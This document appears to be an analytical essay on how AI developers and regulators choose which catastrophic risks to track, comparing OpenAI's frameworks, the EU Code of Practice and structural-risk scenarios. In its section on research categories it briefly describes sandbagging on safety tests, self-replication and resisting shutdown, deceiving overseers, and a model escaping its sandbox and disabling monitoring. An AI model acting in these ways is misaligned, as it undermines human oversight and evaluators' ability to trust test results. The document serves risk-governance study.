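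Plausibility is a lenient standard because it requires a chain of events, similar to those SaferAI's researchers construct, but no minimum probability. A critic who wants to remove a scenario therefore has to show that one step in the chain would not lead to the next. Arguing that the scenario's probability is 0.1% rather than 1% is not enough.

"Net new" is also easier to meet than it sounds, because of the words about scale, actor and cost. Ransomware is decades old, but an attack that let one amateur hit a thousand firms for a few hundred dollars would still count. The fixed date matters too. Suppose each new model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks like much of a change, but after ten of them the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed:

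$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$$

A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never notice, whereas a company that compares it with 2021 would.

OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, and the risk stays on its list whether or not it relaxes the requirements.

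The fifth criterion excludes harms that build up gradually and that people could in principle correct, which describes many diffuse, structural risks. A slow harm can still pass if nobody could reverse it.

Because a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, mistakes are more likely to exclude a risk that qualifies than to admit one that doesn't. Suppose a committee judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A risk that meets all five has only a 59% chance of passing (0.9⁵), while a risk that fails exactly one has about a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.9⁴). Ranking by expected harm is less strict, because very high severity can make up for doubts about other factors. Anyone who uses a test like OpenAI's therefore needs a separate category for risks that narrowly fail.

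### Tracked and research categories

One of OpenAI's two lists contains "tracked categories", which are capabilities that create risks meeting all five criteria. Version 2 of its framework has three. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must put robust safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

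| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
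| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These thresholds specify an ability and sometimes a user, but not a victim, place or date, which an analyst would have to add to get a scenario.

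The other list consists of "research categories". These are capabilities that fail the test but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Version 2 has five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it
- sandbagging, when a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use, for instance by hiding what it can do
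- autonomous replication and adaptation, when a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI has committed to developing threat models for these categories, improving ways of measuring them and publishing summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results and can recommend moving a category from one list to the other. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice.

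Some research categories already affect how OpenAI treats a model. For example, if a model shows long-range autonomy and reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. In response to sandbagging, OpenAI may have to assume that a model's real ability is near the top of the range that its results allow.

### Biological misuse, autonomy and persuasion

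The table applies the five criteria to three risks about which OpenAI made different decisions. OpenAI has published those decisions, shown in the last row, and some of its reasons, but the other entries are an interpretation.

| Criterion | Biological misuse | Long-range autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a novice uses a model to make a known pathogen | Yes: an agent carries out an attack that nobody ordered | Arguably: a campaign incites mass violence |
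| Measurable | Yes, but expensively | Not well enough yet | Partly: changes in opinion are easier to measure than their effects on society |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, in combination with another dangerous ability | Disputed |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Yes | Partly: AI makes an old practice cheaper and more personal |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall an outbreak | Possibly | Often not |
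| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Research | Neither |

Biological misuse fits best. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can follow them with "deep dives" such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. The trial with beginners was a study of that kind, so a risk can meet the second criterion long before anyone has measured it well. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound on what people could get out of a model.

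OpenAI's Preparedness Framework first tracked long-range autonomy as part of a category called "model autonomy". OpenAI split that category up in version 2. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories because their threat models weren't mature enough.

The demotion of autonomy to a research category is understandable, but it exposes a problem with screening capabilities one at a time, which is that they can be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can pursue a plan for weeks but can't break into anything can do only limited harm, and a skilled hacking model that waits for instructions after every step is easier to control. A model with both abilities might get out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run it, and disable the monitoring. OpenAI warned in 2025 that such a combination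 could compromise its ability to track every other risk. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened while autonomy was still only a research category, gave the warning some support.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from both lists. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria, which concern a specific definition of severe harm, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and misuse investigations.

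The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that persuasive AI needs a response from society, but denies that this relieves the developer of responsibility. That seems right. A pandemic also needs a response from society, and OpenAI's own plan for Critical biological capabilities includes helping to improve pandemic preparedness, but that is not a reason for OpenAI to remove biology from its list of tracked risks.

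The argument about severity is harder to answer. Someone who wants persuasion back has to explain how it could kill thousands of people. For example, a campaign of individually tailored messages might turn an ethnic dispute into a massacre. This is plausible because people have incited massacres over the radio. But that precedent also weakens the case that the harm is net new, so they would have to show that AI makes such campaigns much cheaper, larger or easier for an amateur to run. These doubts might justify leaving persuasion off the tracked list, but they are a poor reason to leave it off the research list, which is for capabilities that fail at least one criterion.

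### The planned rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI announced that day, a little more vaguely, that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is probably still in force, as no replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, mentions work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of continuing a training run. The posts on OpenAI's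 *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research to public release.

The August announcement was mostly about dangers that arise while a company trains and tests a model, before the public has access, and it didn't mention changing the five criteria. Thresholds that mainly govern release are of limited use against those dangers, even if the company has chosen its categories well.

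When OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework in 2025, it expected to update it again before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. For a Critical model, version 2 only requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had picked the right category to watch, but it had put off specifying the safeguards, which were the hardest part of the plan.

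### What other developers put on their lists

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its criteria. Meta's February 2025 version required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta had no separate criterion for measurability, but its plausibility criterion included a similar requirement, that its staff be able to simulate at least one threat scenario. Meta's list covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for self-improvement.

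Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both organised their frameworks around dangerous levels of capability, but they treated persuasion differently. Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but left it out of its commitments because it didn't think the capability was understood well enough.

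These companies had access to much the same public research but reached different answers, which suggests that a published test removes little of the judgement involved. It does make it easier to ask a company why it decided as it did.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers have less freedom under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it gets a recognised way of meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous capabilities and applies only to models with "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

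The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. If the Commission doesn't adjust the figure, many companies will have to carry out an assessment that the drafters designed for a handful.

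Four risks go on every signatory's list automatically:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A company can't exclude these risks by arguing that they are improbable or hard to measure. Measure 2.1 also requires it to search for others. The company first lists risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider published research, serious incidents, near misses, the behaviour of similar models, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office or its panel of independent scientists. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

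Appendix 1 of the chapter guides that decision. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of calling a risk systemic, but neither is required. A slow harm that people could eventually repair would fail OpenAI's fifth criterion but could still be on a signatory's list.

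The open search is a good idea because it lets developers consider unfamiliar risks, but it's harder to tell how much difference it makes. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) commits one developer to assessing the four standard risks and identifying any others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, currently covers only the same four. An outsider can't easily tell from a published list whether a company searched carefully and found nothing else or stopped once it had the four it needed.

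Under Measure 2.2, the company must write scenarios for every risk it has identified. This one-sentence rule requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, so one company might write a paragraph about a terrorist and a virus, while another might build a set of models like SaferAI's nine. The scenarios must still be good enough to build risk models on, because the company then has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers. Under the Code, companies therefore screen risks to decide which ones to list, then use something closer to expected harm to decide how to respond.

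### Forecasting the next tier

For most risks on its list, a signatory also has to define tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys or forecasts that it produces with other developers. It has to explain its assumptions.

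Suppose a company's best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks, and the company estimates a 20% chance of reaching tier 3 within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If the tier 3 safeguards would take nine months to build and the probability rises steadily between those two dates, there is roughly a 40% chance that a tier 3 model will arrive before the safeguards are ready. The company should probably start building them now. It also has a reason to study tier 3 cyberattacks before an equally severe scenario whose next tier is five years away. Such a forecast might have prompted OpenAI to finish its plans for Critical cyber capabilities sooner.

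The Code lets a company use something other than tiers if tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four standard risks, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for each of the other three (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control), although it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has none for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation too undeveloped for tiers, and thinks that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

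OpenAI added persuasion to one of its lists about a year after removing it from another. Its five criteria hadn't changed, but the company now also had to satisfy a test written by someone else.

### How the threshold decides the list: 200 deaths

The two OpenAI documents also differ on how much harm a scenario must involve to meet their screening tests. In a hypothetical 2028 case, an extremist group uses a model to send thousands of people in a divided city messages that play on each recipient's fears. A riot follows, and 200 people die.

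| Framework | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | Do 200 deaths reach the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion in a single incident | Yes |

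The riot is well above the governance framework's threshold, so an analyst using that framework would have to take it seriously as a case of harmful manipulation. But it falls well below the threshold in the current Preparedness Framework, and an analyst using that one would set it aside unless the same method could plausibly kill ten times as many people.

The lower threshold matches the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the governance framework has to satisfy. OpenAI chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

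If the 200 people instead died because criminals used a model to shut down a group of hospitals, the attack would also be too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework. But cybersecurity is already a tracked category, because other cyberattacks could be far worse, so the company's safeguards against cyber misuse might stop this one too. The riot doesn't belong to a tracked category, so it isn't covered by such safeguards. A smaller event is therefore covered only if other events in its category are severe enough for the category to be tracked.

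A severity threshold also ignores how often an event happens. An event that kills 200 people and has a 10% chance of happening each year causes 20 expected deaths a year, while one that kills 3,000 and has a 0.5% chance causes 15. A threshold set between 200 and 3,000 deaths would still exclude the first event and include the second.

The figure of 50 deaths applies to a single incident, so it does not cover deaths spread across many incidents. If a model gave 200 people fatal advice about their medicines, one at a time over a year, each incident would cause only one death. OpenAI could still include such a risk, because the governance framework gives its figures as examples of severe harm, not as a complete definition.

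Financial harm has to be larger, relative to deaths and injuries, to meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold than to meet the governance framework's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, then $100 million of damage counts as much as one death or grave injury in the Preparedness Framework. In the governance framework, the figure is $20 million per death. OpenAI probably didn't intend either ratio, but the difference particularly affects cyberattacks, since much of their damage is financial.

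Sources define "severe" differently, so comparing their lists of severe risks requires checking the definitions first. On the MIT survey's scale, 200 deaths would be severe and a loss of $100 billion would be catastrophic. The same loss would not count as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

### Does "measurable" favour what existing tests can see?

The main criticism of these tests concerns the second criterion, that a risk be measurable. Companies already have tests for hacking and for knowledge of biology, so those risks easily qualify. A danger that nobody knows how to test for may be just as serious, but it is less likely to be listed. Money and staff then go to the listed risks, so the tests for them improve and the neglected risks look even less measurable by comparison.

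In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list, even though a nuclear explosion could kill thousands of people. One reason was that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI also pointed out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The decision depended partly on the company's ability to test for the danger, which is unrelated to how many people the danger could kill.

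Sandbagging is more troubling because it can make all the other measurements unreliable. A model that hides its abilities would look safer than it is in all three tracked categories, and the better it was at hiding them, the less testers would learn from its results.

There is still a good argument for keeping the criterion. If a company promises to stop when a model becomes "too manipulative" but can't measure that, its managers will decide what the promise means when the time comes, probably with a launch approaching. A measurable threshold is harder to reinterpret. This argument would be stronger if outsiders could check the measurements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail, so a reader can't judge from it how closely those tests track the harm.

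OpenAI's other answer is that its research categories cover the risks its tracked categories leave out. This is largely true of risks that fail on measurability. Nuclear weapons, sandbagging and long-range autonomy are all on the research list, and OpenAI has promised to work on measuring them. But the framework sets no deadline for that work to succeed and specifies no result that would require moving a risk to the tracked categories. For autonomous replication, the potential response is to convert it to a tracked category, but the framework sets no standard for how much evidence would be enough. A risk could stay on the research list for years while models became steadily more capable in that area.

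OpenAI describes research categories as capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Persuasion has no obvious place there, because people can partly measure it but it falls short on severity or speed. The measurability criterion gets most of the criticism, although OpenAI has a second list for the risks that fail it. Risks that fail on severity or speed have no such list and can disappear from the framework altogether.

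"Measurable" also has a narrow meaning in these documents, referring to tests of what a model can do, usually before release. Some risks are easier to measure in other ways. A company can look for influence operations among its users. In the scenario where many firms sell their shares at once, the danger depends on how many of them rely on the same model. A financial regulator could find this out with a questionnaire, but not by testing the model in a laboratory.

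The EU Code is broader, letting signatories draw on incident records, market analyses, and interviews with experts or members of the public. They must keep gathering information after release and add a safety margin in case their tests underestimate a model. But for the four standard risks, they must still define their tiers by model capabilities.

An organisation could instead list a risk before it can measure it, and require measurability only when it sets a threshold. It could also give each unmeasured risk a deadline. For example, if a company still had no adequate test for long-range autonomy after a year, it would have to treat its most capable models as if they had crossed the threshold. OpenAI already does something similar in individual cases, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. A deadline would penalise the company for lacking a test, which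 would give it a reason to fund one.

The Code requires companies to have measurable tiers for manipulation, whether or not anyone has a good way to measure it. This may lead to better research, or companies may adopt a weak test to have something to report. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which at least makes it obvious that the work isn't finished.

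## Giving structural scenarios their own place

Suppose that over 20 years companies replace most of their staff with AI systems, because any company that doesn't would lose business to those that do. Wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, and politicians find they can ignore voters but not those companies. Nobody attacked anyone, every system did what its owner wanted, and historians can't identify when things went wrong. A developer that tested each new model might have found nothing dangerous in any of them.

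Analysts who look for an attacker, a fault or a sudden event will miss scenarios like this one. This is the reason to reserve places for structural scenarios instead of judging them by the same criteria as cyberattacks and epidemics.

Danger can also build up slowly inside a single organisation. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, and NASA kept flying. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift towards accepting danger, and that an organisation can comply fully with its safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Its cases are Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Because all three ended in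 failure, they are good evidence of how drift leads to disaster but not of how often it does. Estimating how often would also require studying organisations that drifted without a disaster.

### Where structural scenarios drop out

OpenAI's speed criterion and its figure of 50 deaths in a single incident both tend to exclude structural scenarios. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, perhaps because their risk equation suits a chain of events with a start and an end. In a structural scenario, the harm often feeds back into its causes, so one year's harm changes the numbers for the next.

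Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives structural risks their own category but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It mostly sets structural risks aside because they are a much bigger category, each often needs its own remedy, and addressing them may require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create.

This is a reasonable way to divide work inside a company, and some of the paper's technical methods should help with structural risks too. But if every developer makes the same choice, someone else has to study the remaining risks, including the competitive dynamics that experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put among the most severe.

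The simplest remedy is a quota. An analyst with room for ten scenarios could reserve two places for structural ones and compare those candidates only with each other. A vague story could then get a place just because it is structural, so the analyst needs to be strict about what counts as a finished scenario.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when AI systems seize control. In an accumulative catastrophe, less severe harms gradually weaken a society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main example, a "perfect storm" of manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

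The distinction matters because assessing harms one at a time can hide an accumulative catastrophe. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10 on some scale, and five separate harms each reduce that limit by 1.5. The limit is now 2.5, so a shock of 3, which the society would once have survived, makes it collapse. An analyst who scored the five harms separately might rank all of them as minor, and one who studied only the final shock would not see why it did so much damage.

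*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that doesn't need a final shock. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so even a selfish ruler needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people, and people become less able to steer them. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and consumers without wages have little to spend.

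"Gradual Disempowerment" points to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and tend to depend less on their citizens. It also argues that we can't rely on one system to correct another. For example, a government could deal with poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

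In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the absolute version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The paper supports the early steps of its argument much better than the last. Companies have reasons to automate, and governments respond to whoever pays them. But the loss of control would be global and permanent only if every country's attempts to stop it failed.

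### Making a slow scenario concrete

A structural scenario needs at least five things: the competing actors, the incentive each of them faces, the feedback loop that keeps the process going, a point after which the process becomes hard to reverse, and observable signs along the way. The incentive should be strong enough to sway even people who know the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. A rival could hold the same view, and both could end up with the weapons.

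*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a smaller scenario than the end of human influence. Organisations turn to language models for advice on policy and strategy, where it is hard to tell good advice from bad even afterwards. Because they don't notice the errors, they trust the models more and check them less. Other organisations see the models in use, take this as a sign that they work, and adopt them too. Pilditch argues that the harm then grows faster than one would expect from the number of bad answers.

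The table describes this scenario and one part of gradual disempowerment. Several entries go beyond what either paper specifies. Kulveit and colleagues treat the tipping points as an open research question, so an analyst has to propose a tipping point and defend it.

| Element | Advice on hard decisions | A state that lives on AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Ministries and the consultancies that advise them | Employers, AI companies and governments |
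| Incentive | Produce plans faster and more cheaply than rivals | Cut labour costs, or attract the companies that pay the most tax |
| Feedback loop | Unnoticed errors raise trust, and trust reduces checking | Workers lose influence, which makes it easier to favour automation |
| Costly to reverse once | Nobody on the staff can do the analysis without AI | Most tax revenue comes from a few companies that could leave |
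| Signs | How often staff overrule the model, and how it does on cases with known answers | Wages as a share of national income, and the share of tax that workers pay |

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) offers a way to find more such scenarios by sorting structural risks into three kinds. Some begin with social pressures, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model. Others begin with an AI system, such as recommendation algorithms that change what people believe. In the third kind, the main danger is the feedback loop between social pressures and AI systems. Kilian admits that deciding which came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. This may not matter much, since an analyst can start at any point in a loop and still trace all of it.

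Kilian's three drivers (trust, power and incentives) are more useful in practice. For each actor, the analyst can ask whom it distrusts, what power it could gain or lose, and what it is rewarded for. The answers may differ between a company's employees, the company and its government, so Kilian asks about each level separately.

### Drawing the feedback loop

Analysts can check the logic of a feedback loop with a causal-loop diagram, which connects variables with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the second variable moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing, so a change in any variable leads to further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so it counteracts the change.

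In Kilian's account, for example, distrust of China led the United States to restrict chip exports there, which accelerated China's development of its own chips. If that progress makes Americans more distrustful, every link is positive and the loop is reinforcing, so a policy meant to preserve a lead intensifies the race.

A reinforcing loop doesn't necessarily run out of control. Suppose each trip round the loop produces a further change *g* times as large as the previous one. If *g* is less than 1, the changes add up to a limited total:

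$$\text{Total change} = \frac{\text{first change}}{1-g}$$

If *g* is 0.5, an initial increase of 10 grows to 20, and if *g* is 0.9, it grows to 100. If *g* is 1 or more, the increase continues until something outside the loop stops it. The diagram alone doesn't show whether a loop is a nuisance or a catastrophe, so the analyst needs at least a rough idea of how strong each arrow is.

The analyst also has to look for balancing loops, in which harm provokes responses that limit it. Jedlička criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that society moves towards disaster with little resistance. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička also expects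 Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ so much.

This is a good criticism, though the machine-breakers are an awkward example, since Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could stop it early. So the analyst should draw the balancing loop, in which job losses cause protests and protests lead to limits on automation, and then say what would break it. In this scenario, it might break once the police no longer need human recruits who could refuse an order. Two other scenarios are that the protests succeed, or that they turn into a conflict that does more damage than the job losses.

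### Measuring the signs

Kilian proposes a structural risk index to track whether a country is becoming more exposed. It would cover how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have built it into their work, whether policy is keeping up, and how dependent people and organisations have become on it. The analyst would score every measure on the same scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine the scores into a total. Much of the data already exists, for example at the OECD and in Stanford's AI Index.

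The overall score would be less useful than its parts. One country might score 90 for dependence and 10 for military use, and another the reverse. Both average 50, but only the second is very relevant to a scenario about war. Kilian also says that the index would measure the forces behind the risks, not the size of any risk, so a rise from 50 to 60 wouldn't mean a catastrophe had become 20% more likely.

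The index could also supply starting values for a simulation. In an agent-based model, a program represents companies, governments and individuals as separate agents, gives each rules of behaviour, and runs their interactions hundreds or thousands of times. An analyst might find that a race to release models slows down when two of five simulated companies agree to wait, or only when all five do. The result depends on the rules the analyst wrote, so it isn't a forecast, but it can show which assumption matters most and so what to investigate in the real world. Kilian warns that a model with too many agents and too much detail stops being useful.

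### A nuclear crisis that nobody wants

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI and nuclear deterrence shows how fully an analyst can develop a structural scenario. In this invented version, set in 2032, the weaker of two rival states has 50 mobile missile launchers and protects them by moving them around. The stronger state gets better at finding them by using AI to combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The weaker state begins to doubt that enough launchers would survive an attack for it to retaliate. It plans to scatter them at the first sign of trouble and lets local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Then a crisis starts over something else, such as a collision at sea. The launchers leave their bases, the stronger state sees them go, and each side has to decide whether the other is about to strike.

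The first link is that AI makes the launchers easier to find. Kilian writes that better remote sensing had worried analysts for over a decade, since deterrence relies on hardened sites and concealment, and that AI could make the problem worse. The direction is plausible, but finding more launchers is a long way from being able to destroy them all. If the stronger state can find and destroy each launcher with 90% reliability, and the 50 outcomes are independent, its chance of getting every one is

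$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

On average, five launchers would survive. Even at 99% reliability, the chance of complete success is only about 60%, and few leaders would risk losing a city at those odds. Submarines at sea would be even harder to find. However, the outcomes might not be independent. If the AI learned to recognise the one type of truck that accompanies every launcher, it could find them all at once, though it might lose them all if the weaker state noticed and changed its trucks.

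The second link, that the weaker state comes to doubt its forces, is easier to believe because it doesn't require the tracking to work. Kilian notes that even a suspected ability to destroy an arsenal could upset the balance. Kilian makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, citing Russia's apparent leak about a nuclear-powered underwater drone as something that damaged trust. The stronger state would also find it difficult to reassure the weaker one. It could prove that it can't find the launchers only by revealing how its tracking works, and the weaker state would still have reason to suspect that it was hiding something better.

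The last link is the decision to strike early. Suppose the weaker state's leaders measure losses on a scale up to 100 and expect to lose 80 if they strike first. If they wait and the other side strikes, they lose more, but if nobody strikes, they lose nothing. Striking first minimises their expected loss only if the probability *p* that the other side will strike is high enough:

$$p > \frac{\text{loss from striking first}}{\text{loss from being struck first}}$$

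When their launchers are safe, being struck first might do them 82 units of harm, only a little more than striking first, because they could still threaten retaliation and deter further attacks. They would then have to be about 98% sure that an attack was coming for striking first to make sense. If they expect to lose the launchers, being struck first might do 100 units of harm, and the threshold drops to 80%.

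That is still a lot of certainty for leaders to have in a crisis, so on these numbers a deliberate first strike remains unlikely. But the stronger state can make the same calculation. It knows its rival now has less reason to wait, so it has more reason to fear an attack, and the rival knows this too. Smaller steps, such as moving the launchers or loosening control over them, are also much less damaging than a nuclear strike, so leaders will take them at much lower probabilities. The more realistic danger may be that both sides take several of these steps and then someone misreads a radar screen.

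Nuclear-armed states have been through serious crises without launching a nuclear strike, so there is no precedent for the whole chain. An analyst could still watch for signs of its early stages, such as more launchers away from their bases in peacetime, shorter times between a warning and a decision to fire, and new rules that let commanders act alone. Once those rules are in place, the process probably also becomes hard to reverse, because a government that fears losing contact with its forces won't readily take the authority back.

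Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find the decisions that could go wrong in such a system. It grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents that can happen even when every component does its job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks at what AI developers could learn from past disasters, similarly argues that risk depends on the structure of the whole system and that the best defence is often a design in which the dangerous condition can't arise.

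The method has four steps:

1. The analyst names the loss and the hazard that could lead to it. Here the loss is nuclear war, and the hazard is that leaders believe they must use their weapons or lose them.
2. The analyst draws who controls what, and what information comes back to them. The president commands the generals, the generals command the launchers, and satellites and spies report to the president.
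3. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, and if it ends too soon or lasts too long.
4. The analyst works out how each of these could happen, including cases where everyone follows the rules.

The order to scatter the launchers is dangerous at almost any time, because an early order looks like preparation for an attack and a late one may come after the launchers have been destroyed. The state could instead keep some launchers scattered all year, so that moving them no longer suggests an attack is coming. A causal-loop diagram would help explain why the pressure on the two states grew over the years, but it wouldn't lead an analyst to this order.

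### Can anyone prove such a scenario wrong?

Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction that uses words such as "significantly" is hard to falsify and so does little to improve a risk model. Gradual disempowerment has this problem badly. Kulveit and colleagues say the relative version could occur alongside rapid growth and apparent prosperity. Good economic news therefore doesn't count against it, but bad news seems to count in its favour. Proponents can also move the predicted date to 2045 if nothing has happened by 2035.

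An analyst can fix much of this by testing the links separately and committing in advance to how they will interpret the results. Kulveit and colleagues report that wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, so a large fall would be informative. The analyst might promise to drop the scenario if AI does half of a country's office work by 2035 and wages still make up at least 55% of its national income. Researchers can already test the political link by studying countries that became rich from oil. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That is only one country, but it suggests that the scenario should specify how strong a state's institutions are when the new money arrives.

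Nobody can safely test the last step of an accumulative scenario, a permanent loss of human influence. The same is true of a sudden AI takeover, so the difficulty of testing is a weak reason to prefer decisive scenarios to accumulative ones.

It may also be unclear how much of the harm is due to AI. Wages can fall as a share of income because of trade or weaker unions, and satellites would improve without AI. Researchers can sometimes separate the causes by comparing industries or regions that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. Doctors showed in a similar way that smoking causes lung cancer, though they couldn't tell which patients would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked. This is harder for nuclear crises because there are few nuclear-armed states to compare.

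How much attribution matters depends on the decision. A court needs a good estimate of AI's contribution to hold a developer liable, but a general can decide to hide launchers better without one. Suppose, though, that the weaker state's leaders put the chance of a successful disarming strike at 4% with ordinary sensors and 5% with AI. Limits on military AI would then remove only a fifth of the risk they perceive, and people who study satellites should probably take on the scenario.

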